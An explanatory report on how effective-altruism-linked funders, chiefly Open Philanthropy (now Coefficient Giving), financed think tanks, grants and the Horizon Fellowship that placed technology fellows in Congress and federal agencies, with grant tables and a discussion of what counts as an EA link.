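# Effective altruism's influence on US AI policy: how its funders and researchers entered Washington and what the record shows

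## What is effective altruism, and when does someone count as linked to it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It began in Oxford around 2009, with a focus on global poverty. Part of the movement later turned to the risks of artificial intelligence, and donors and researchers with ties to it have paid for think tanks, fellowships and advocacy on AI in Washington. By 2026 officials in the Trump administration were attacking it by name. How much influence the movement has had depends partly on who counts as belonging to it, and people who argue about that often don't say what test they use.

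### From a drowning child to artificial intelligence

The movement's roots go back to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, prompted by hunger among refugees from East Bengal. Singer imagines a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passerby should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. The principle behind that judgement is that anyone who can prevent something very bad by making a comparatively small sacrifice ought to do so. Under this principle distance doesn't matter, so a child starving abroad has the same claim as the child in the pond. Critics have mostly objected that this demands too much. There is always another child to help, so anyone who followed Singer strictly would have to keep giving until they were close to poverty.

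Effective altruists took a milder position and concentrated on where the money should go. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which publishes data-driven comparisons of charities. Earlier evaluators had looked at measures such as overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP in an explainer carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, in autumn 2026. GiveWell instead compared charities by how much good they did. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. The Oxford group chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011, when it needed a title for an umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

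Finding where a dollar does the most good requires comparing causes as well as charities. Coefficient Giving (2025), the main funder linked to the movement, scores causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how far more money would help). Factory farming scores well because it affects billions of animals and has few donors. Some effective altruists argued that the risk of human extinction also scores well.

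Their reason was longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that none of them would live if humanity went extinct. If ten trillion people could live in the future, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten million lives in expectation, far more than a donor could hope to save by spending the same money on malaria.

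Nobody can check a one-in-a-million estimate the way GiveWell can check a malaria programme. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. When the goal is to make global catastrophe less likely, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful and rely on judgement and ranking. Other critics reject the moral premise and hold that failing to bring a happy person into existence wrongs nobody.

People can worry about AI without being longtermists, though. For someone who sees a several percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, the danger to people alive today is reason enough. Coefficient Giving also makes the ordinary economic argument that competing firms spend too little on safety, because the leading companies quickly gain the rewards of advancing AI while the risks fall on others. Economists usually recommend public rules for this kind of problem, which helps explain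 why some of the money went to Washington.

The rationalists are a neighbouring movement that formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people might kill everyone. According to The Standard, the two groups share many members, a habit of reasoning in probabilities and a conviction that preventing extinction should be a high priority. But effective altruism started with charity and added AI later, while Yudkowsky's circle was concerned with AI from early on. A person can belong to one group and not the other. For example, plenty of people who give to malaria charities have no interest in Yudkowsky.

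### The movement's account of itself

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, counts that as a strength but concedes that it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told," as he told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In the same article, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause, but added that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

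Surveys of the community show that its members favor different causes. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, a write-up of one of the earlier annual surveys, reports that respondents would give 29.7 percent of resources to global health and development, 23.2 percent to AI risks, 18.7 percent to farm animals and 16 percent to other existential risks. Global health has the largest single share, but AI and the other existential risks together come to 39.2 percent. Moss and Schmiess, reporting on another of these surveys, found that support for longtermist causes rises with a person's engagement in the movement. Yet the people polled for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* were lukewarm about making longtermist causes the movement's main focus. Perhaps the enthusiasm is concentrated among the most engaged members. The label alone is not enough to infer that a person ranks AI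 first.

The 2024 community survey gives the best picture of who effective altruists are. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that respondents were 70 percent left-leaning, 68.8 percent male and 75 percent white, with an average age of 32.4. Only 4.5 percent placed themselves on the right. Among highly engaged respondents, 12.8 percent gave government and policy as their main career strategy, compared with 7.2 percent of the less engaged. The 2,078 respondents were all volunteers, and not all were American. Because the movement's true membership is unknown, no one can say how well they represent it.

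### The main funder

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna funded most of the grants tied to effective altruism's work in Washington through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. Staff at Open Philanthropy chose the grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It remains linked to GiveWell through their boards, as Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld of GiveWell sits on Open Philanthropy's.

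Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that it also funded global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism community itself. Its link to the movement therefore goes beyond its staff sharing the movement's ideas.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, that it now advised many donors, and that outsiders kept confusing it with better-known organisations. Its stated mission, method of choosing causes and partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same. This report uses the old name for events before that date and the new name for later ones.

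### How outsiders work on policy in Washington

Think tanks are mostly nonprofits or university centres whose staff write reports, brief officials and testify to Congress. They have no formal power, but they offer time and expertise that government staff lack. One of them, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started with Open Philanthropy money.

A congressional fellowship places an expert in a member of Congress's office, usually for about a year, to work much like any other aide. An outside organisation pays the fellow, because members run their offices on small budgets and few can afford a specialist in machine learning. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress this way since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has helped to fund, does the same with technology specialists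 and also places them in federal agencies and think tanks.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, and the parties can extend the loan to four. The employee can stay on the home institution's payroll, and the agency and the institution negotiate how much of the salary, if any, the agency repays. The employee does government work under government supervision and is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. A nonprofit can therefore use a donor's money to pay someone who works in a federal agency. The practice is lawful, and IPA loans are common. The National Science Foundation has long used them to fill many of its programme posts with university scientists.

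Some of these people help write executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot authorize spending that Congress has withheld, and a successor can cancel it with a signature. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. White House staff draft the text and circulate it to agencies for comment, so little-known aides can shape it.

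A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can take tax-deductible gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. Private foundations face a tax on lobbying so steep that it effectively bans it. An advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Many causes have both a charity and an advocacy group. These rules define lobbying narrowly, as pressing legislators, or urging the public to press them, on specific legislation. Nonpartisan analysis and testimony at a committee's written request don't count as lobbying, so a charity can publish as many papers as it likes arguing that AI is dangerous.

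### Four grades of link

Given all these routes, a phrase like "EA-linked official" can rest on evidence of very different kinds.

Money is the easiest link to document. A person counts as linked by money if an EA-linked funder pays for their post, directly or through an employer, and grant records often show whether one does. A grant shows that the funder wanted the work done, but it is poor evidence of what the recipient believes. The test is also broad. It can include some zoning reformers, because Coefficient Giving also describes itself as the earliest major funder of the "yes in my backyard" campaign for more housing.

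Past employment means a job at one of the movement's own organisations, such as GiveWell, the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy. Jobs at places that only received a grant belong under money, because otherwise every researcher on a funded project at Georgetown would count as a former EA employee. A past job is stronger evidence of conviction than a grant, because people choose where they work. It also gives them contacts in the movement, though the job may have been ten years ago.

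Whether people call themselves effective altruists ought to be the best evidence of what they believe, but the label has become a liability, first after the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who was once the movement's public face, and again with the attacks of 2026. Someone who drops it may have changed their mind or may only be protecting their reputation.

Sharing an idea with effective altruists is the weakest kind of link to the movement. In AI policy, the shared idea is that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and most of them presumably did not get that idea from effective altruism.

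### The Amodeis

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, its president, both disclaim effective altruism. In September 2026, a memo by a Trump political adviser, circulating in the White House, named them among the people who built the EA network. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports the memo alongside their own statements. Dario has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, and Daniela told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

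That *Wired* interview annoyed people inside the movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum from March 2025, lists the ties that its writer thought the company was playing down. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and served as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Early investors in Anthropic included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, another large EA donor. Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and was once Dario's housemate, is married to Daniela and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

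The Amodeis are linked by money, though through investment in a business rather than grants for policy work. Dario is also linked by past employment, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, while Daniela's best-known earlier jobs were at the payments company Stripe and at OpenAI. Both share the movement's concern about catastrophic risk, but neither describes themselves as an effective altruist today. Daniela may once have done so. A commenter under the post quoted her 2017 wedding page, apparently in her words, which said that she and her partner were excited about effective altruism. Other commenters thought it was a low blow to use the page. Marriage is rightly not one of the four grades, since it shows whom a person knows but not what that person thinks.

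The post was written to argue a critic's case, but its main claims are easy to check, and AFP reports several of the same ties. The fairest reading came from a commenter who works at Anthropic and identifies as an effective altruist. The commenter called Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations, and found the *Wired* quotations misleading when taken alone. Daniela has since moved closer to that view, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology without belonging to the party. The commenter also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA. A tie to the movement therefore does not predict whether someone will side with the company.

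### Counting "EA people in Washington"

Consider a hypothetical analyst who spent ten years on Chinese military technology at the Pentagon and then joined CSET, where a grant from Open Philanthropy covers her salary. She has never been to an EA meeting and thinks talk of extinction is overblown, so her only link to EA is the funding. The Amodeis have several ties to the movement but work for a private company, while this analyst, with one tie, might brief the Commerce Department.

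Put her among five other invented people, and the total depends on the test.

| Person | Money | Past employment | Self-description | Shared ideas on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CSET analyst | yes | no | no | no |
| Horizon fellow in a Senate office, there for the technology work | yes | no | no | no |
| Agency official, formerly at Open Philanthropy, who fears an AI catastrophe | no | yes | no | yes |
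| Foreign-aid aide who calls herself an effective altruist | no | no | yes | no |
| Committee lawyer who fears an AI catastrophe and has never met an effective altruist | no | no | no | yes |
| Grant-funded researcher, formerly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who uses the label and fears an AI catastrophe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In this small example of Washington, six people count as linked to effective altruism if any one of the four links is enough, but only one does if all four are required. Counting by money gives three people and counting by ideas also gives three, but only one person is in both groups. The foreign-aid aide says she belongs to the movement but has no role in AI policy.

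The right test depends on the accusation. Funding is what matters if the complaint is that private donors are paying for public advice, whatever the analyst privately believes. Showing that an ideology has captured an agency requires evidence of belief, which a grant record can't supply. Neither funding nor belief measures influence. The analyst might write a paper that officials copy into a rule, while the researcher with all four ties might be unable to get a meeting for two years.

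## Who paid, how much, and for what?

Public records show where much of the money went. Open Philanthropy published the amount and purpose of many of its grants, and American foundations have to list their grants in tax filings. From 2019 to 2025, the grants on record from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to seven organisations that do policy work in Washington came to about $180 million. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the money doesn't appear in either source.

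### The grants on record

CSET received the most money. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it under Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Matheny later worked in the White House and then became president of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and made five more gifts by May 2025.

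The other recipients are the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank; Horizon; the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which began publishing in 2023; and SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit. Most of the sums below come from the funders. The Horizon figures come from Longterm Wiki's online reference entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and from tax filings compiled by Granted AI. The last two rows come from copies of the grant pages in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* and *Grant*.

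| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch the think tank | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | After January 2019 | $8 million | General support, particularly AI and security | Good Ventures |
| CSET | Third round | $42 million | Expand, and fund the centre through 2025 | CSET |
| Georgetown University | December 2021 and 2022 | $246,564 and $239,061 | Fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy | Open Philanthropy |
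| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
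| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| Horizon | At its founding | $2.9 million | Seed funding | Longterm Wiki |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | General support | Granted AI |
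| FAI | June 2023 | $552,500 | Policy research and advocacy on AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| FAI | July 2024 | $423,500 | "Exit grant" for operations | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | Longterm Wiki |
| SeedAI | March 2025 | $1,610,178 | General support, including policy on AI testing | Longterm Wiki |

The July 2024 date for RAND's $5 million is an inference. Open Philanthropy mentions support in July 2024 on the page for its August gift, presumably meaning the $5 million. CNAS also received two small grants from Open Philanthropy, $101,187 for a working group on military AI and $24,350 for planning.

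CSET's three rounds add up to $105 million, nearly three fifths of the total. The Hewlett Foundation, which is not an EA funder, also gave the centre $3 million in March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*) and another $275,000 in October 2024.

CNAS has a wider mix of donors. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, another compilation of tax filings, lists $12.2 million from 32 grantmakers between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, at $3.5 million, followed by the Smith Richardson Foundation ($2.1 million) and the Carnegie Corporation ($1.2 million). The $3.5 million is far less than the $13.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in its two large grants. Filings lag, a three-year grant is paid in instalments, and other bodies can pay a grant that Open Philanthropy recommends, so neither kind of record gives the right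 total on its own.

Open Philanthropy started CSET because it thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and might encourage an arms race. It argued that better advice would help officials take those dangers seriously. This was not a case for regulating AI, and Open Philanthropy listed as one of the grant's risks that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. By June 2023 it was paying FAI for advocacy as well as research, which suggests that it had become less worried about acting too early.

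### What the table leaves out

Open Philanthropy did not publish a page for every grant. Its staff decided case by case and sometimes held a page back at the grantee's request, according to the funder's *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

Open Philanthropy also had a separate advocacy arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, among the fund's recipients, along with housing campaigns such as California YIMBY, which received nearly $3 million. Early on, ARI's co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, told Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that he was paying for the group entirely himself. The fund's money may have come later, which would reconcile the two accounts.

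Money given through donor-advised funds is harder to trace. A donor pays into an account at a charity such as Vanguard Charitable, takes the tax deduction and later suggests where the money should go. The tax filing then names the charity, not the donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records that Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Coefficient Giving names the National Philanthropic Trust as one of the organizations that pay the grants it recommends, so some of the $7.5 million could be Open Philanthropy's. The filing gives the grant's purpose as "health", which doesn't settle the question.

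Money also passes through other nonprofits. Matsakis found that Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank, initially funded IAPS. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two run congressional fellowships that predate Horizon, so a little EA-linked money may be supporting fellows unfamiliar with effective altruism.

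Some donors remain unknown. Daniel Colson, who once co-directed a project to start EA groups at every college, told Matsakis that anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided the initial funding for his AI Policy Institute. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes an unnamed donor who chooses AI safety grants one at a time with help from the organization's staff. Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

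### Who decides

Most grants begin when a staff member, called the grant investigator, spots a possible grantee and gets in touch. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator researches the grant for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, before asking managers and senior leadership for conditional approval. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to an outside body such as Good Ventures, which does legal checks and pays. In 2024 the median American nonprofit received its money 22 days after approval.

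The outside body formally has the final say, but over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through. This is only weak evidence that the body is a rubber stamp, because staff who know that a donor dislikes a project may never bring it to any vote.

According to an earlier description from Open Philanthropy, up to 40 percent of a programme officer's grants could be ones that Karnofsky and Tuna were not convinced by but could imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to another 10 percent could go ahead after basic checks, even if the two could not imagine supporting them.

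The donors' preferences mattered in at least one area of AI policy. FAI's $423,500 in July 2024 was an exit grant, a funder's last payment when it ends its support, usually meant to give the recipient time to find other money. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* gives no reason for the exit. But after the 2024 election, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, confirmed a related rumour on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". FAI may have been one of those cases, but that is a guess.

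Muehlhauser played down the effect. He said his team regularly sent such projects to other donors and had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" available for them, but had found few that were good enough in years of searching. A critic in the same discussion thought the team had missed people because of its own earlier choices, and that outside donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. The critic also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI governance, and the critic conceded that the share there could be much lower, but they never agreed on a figure.

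### Conditions, and control over findings

Coefficient Giving doesn't normally ask grantees for written reports. Its grant investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Formal reports are common only when the law requires them, as it can for grants to individuals or companies and grants for lobbying. The terms for RAND were especially loose, since Matheny could spend each of the six gifts at his discretion.

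The published process has no stage at which the funder reads or approves research before it comes out, but staff at CSET and CNAS checked Open Philanthropy's pages about their grants before publication. A funder can still affect what a think tank produces by choosing whom to fund and whether to renew. In 2019 Open Philanthropy praised Matheny for his attention to the risks of new technology and for sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible. It warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left.

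Coefficient Giving applied the same kind of selection in its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026. It excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks and told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their chances. It also said it expected strong applicants to disagree with its staff on many points. Under these terms, it would not have funded a study of biased hiring software, for example, but it might have funded a researcher who thought the extinction argument was overblown.

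People also move between funders and grantees. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she became CSET's director of strategy. In July 2026 Caleb Watney left the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had backed early, to run Coefficient Giving's work on US AI policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Coefficient Giving requires its investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, because they are often close to the people they fund. None of this shows that a funder changed a finding. The more likely effect is that people who share a funder's concerns find it easier to get paid to write about those concerns.

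### The smaller donors

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public data and best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the next largest donor.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
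| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

These sums cover AI safety as a whole, including laboratory research, so they can't be added to the Washington grants. The sums also vary in reliability. The 2026 figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year.

Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants in 2025. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which are more restrictive policies than Open Philanthropy wanted when it founded CSET. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, totaling at most a few million dollars a year.

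The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, has received some Open Philanthropy money, according to Matsakis, but most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has mainly contributed a recommendation. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* endorses Horizon after interviews with fellows and others in Washington, but does not state how much Founders Pledge members have given.

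### The money expected after 2026

In October 2023 Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk to date at more than $330 million. By the bulletin's estimate, Coefficient Giving spent more than that in 2025 alone. Most of the growth it has described in detail is in research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the organisation's total of more than $1 billion. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its latest account of the programme, Coefficient Giving says it is giving substantially more than the $168 million it committed in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It also launched Project Tailwind, which is meant to encourage larger new AI safety organisations.

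The bulletin's guess of $1 billion for 2026 may be too high. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because starting new organisations takes staff time that could go to larger grants for existing ones. By September, though, Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

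A much larger sum depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, as both plan to do. The listings would turn the paper wealth of founders and employees into money they can give away. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that this would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That projection covers every cause, and nobody knows what share would reach AI policy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if the money for outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from their shares, the budget for scrutiny rises and falls with their valuations.

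Berger defends this kind of giving by arguing that philanthropy is right for causes that have a strong ethical case but lack majority support. His examples were animal welfare and global health. His argument is harder to apply to federal AI law, which would bind the majority who had not been persuaded.

### Leicht's warning about concentration

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that new money for AI safety policy could damage the cause its donors care about. In *The Flood*, he expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich within months and to want to spend on safety policy. Few groups in Washington are ready to take the money, because doing so requires an established advocacy organisation, a credible super PAC and people who know Congress. Donors would therefore have to choose between giving large sums to a handful of groups and holding back. If they gave,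 the spending would be large, visible and tied to one set of tactics, and opponents would organise against it. Leicht says that heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and funded CAISI, the federal AI testing body, in return for preempting many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht believes that the groups were waiting for a better deal and were tied to allies, including labour unions and child safety campaigners, who would never trade away state laws. He argues that legislators with unusual ideas about AI safety will have learned to expect attack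 ads if they propose them.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, so the episode doesn't show that concentrated funding lost the movement a law. The episode also involves only one bill. His claim about the shortage of organisations is better supported, since Muehlhauser, who worked at the main funder, had also found plenty of money but few groups to give it to on the right of center. The new donors wouldn't fix this by themselves, because they would reduce Good Ventures' dominance among funders but leave the number of recipients about the same.

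Leicht proposes building a wider range of groups before the money arrives, including ones that disagree with the current coalition. EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund that makes small early grants and expects most of them to yield little. The fund could increase the number of groups, but it is less clear that it would widen the range of opinion, because its main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, as Open Philanthropy's was.

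## How did funded fellows get into Congress and federal agencies?

Some of the money paid the salaries of people who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies, mainly through the Horizon Fellowship, which grew from 15 fellows in 2022 to 35 in 2026. Fellows found placements fairly easily because few government staff understood AI and a fellow cost the host office nothing. When Open Philanthropy planned its own programme in 2021, it noted that 100 offices had shown interest in 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019. TechCongress, a nonprofit that sends technologists to Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

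### Open Philanthropy's own fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2021. The funder wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity. Besides the right level of seniority, it would mainly look for applicants with "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", an aptitude for policy work and some knowledge of emerging technology.

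Open Philanthropy used softer wording on the general application page, inviting people with an interest in, or expertise relevant to, the long-term effects of these technologies on society. It was franker again that August, when it answered questions on the Forum about how the programme compared with older ones. It said the training and target offices would be much like those of TechCongress and the AAAS, but that it was "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. Luke Muehlhauser was the programme officer.

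Applicants sent in essays and a CV, which outside advisers helped review. Those selected for the think-tank and agency tracks trained part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, plus a weekend in Washington. Those bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation. The programme's staff then introduced candidates to hiring managers, commented on their writing samples and coached them for interviews. The host made the final choice, and candidates who found no host in the time allowed left the programme. Placements lasted a year, or six months for junior fellows at think tanks, and could run for twice as long if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed.

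In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow. Some went to fellows directly and some to their hosts, and the rest covered running the programme. The grant paid for a cohort that started before Horizon existed as a separate organisation, though later accounts often call it Horizon's seed funding. Open Philanthropy made further grants to launch the institute.

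Of the 15 fellows on the list Open Philanthropy published, ten went to think tanks, including Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three went to federal agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Pentagon's policy office. Two went to Congress. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, to help with technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus. The other joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

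The fellows had mixed backgrounds, according to biographies that Open Philanthropy put online, which suggests that the "alignment" test was applied loosely. Three of the 15 had worked at research centres concerned with existential risk or the long-term future, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But a junior fellow at CSET had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau and had organised for Data for Black Lives, a group that later helped to brief Congress on the civil rights harms of existing AI systems. Another fellow, at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worked on equity in government technology.

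### The Horizon Institute

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy and then turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he traced the idea to his time hiring for CSET. He said he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and that it was safer to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He knew of few programmes he could send the technical people to.

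Horizon kept most of the original design. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the current application process consists of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026, for placements that begin in spring or summer 2027. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and applications. Horizon pays a salary and benefits once the placement begins, while the host supervises and directs the work.

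Fellows are funded for one or two years and can spend the first at a think tank and the second in government. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, plus a health insurance stipend. The figures for the 2026 cohort were $113,000 and $75,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he didn't want to set pay so high that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary, since the aim was for fellows to stay.

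The Horizon Institute for Public Service's first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, the call for the 2024 cohort. *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a Horizon job advertisement from 2026, puts the total since 2022 at more than 80, with another 35 in training or on their way to placements that year, so the 2024 and 2025 cohorts must have had more than 45 fellows between them. Horizon's hosts now include the White House, but there is no public breakdown by type of host for the later cohorts like the one for 2022. The closest available figure is a 2025 press count of 15 fellows in congressional offices, nine of them Republican and six Democratic.

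Horizon advertises a placement rate of 100 percent, or "nearly 100%" in the latest call. Under the 2021 rules, the rate would have been 100 percent by definition, because candidates officially became fellows only once they had a host. The advertised rate is still believable, given how many offices want free help.

The figures on what fellows do after the fellowship are less precise. When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now says "a large majority" have. Neither figure separates jobs in Senate offices from jobs at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funds, so they don't show how many former fellows work in government.

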